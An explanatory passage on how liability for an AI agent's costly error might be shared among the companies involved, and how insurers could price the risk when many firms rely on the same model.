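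Under shared liability, each party pays according to its contribution to the failure, which gives all of them a reason to take care. A court might hold the retailer 60% responsible for the kettle order, the agent supplier 30% and the kettle supplier 10%, so they would bear $10,800, $5,400 and $1,800 of the $18,000 loss. But setting those percentages would require logs from several companies and probably expert witnesses, who could easily cost more than the loss itself. When the victim is an outsider, the law could let them collect the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the bill. That is much fairer to the victim, though the richest company may end up paying the shares of bankrupt partners.

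Insurance could pay victims without a long dispute about fault, especially if the law required it, as many countries do for cars. Insurers could also charge less for agents with good controls. To set a price, they need to know how often agents fail and whether many fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $20,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $2 million, and will almost never see more than 130. If all the companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits everyone at once, the average is still $2 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $200 million in a year when the fault occurred.

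An insurer can limit how many customers it covers that use the same model, but to do this it must know which models its customers and their trading partners use. Or it can cap its total payout, but this leaves some victims unpaid in the year when most of them need the money.
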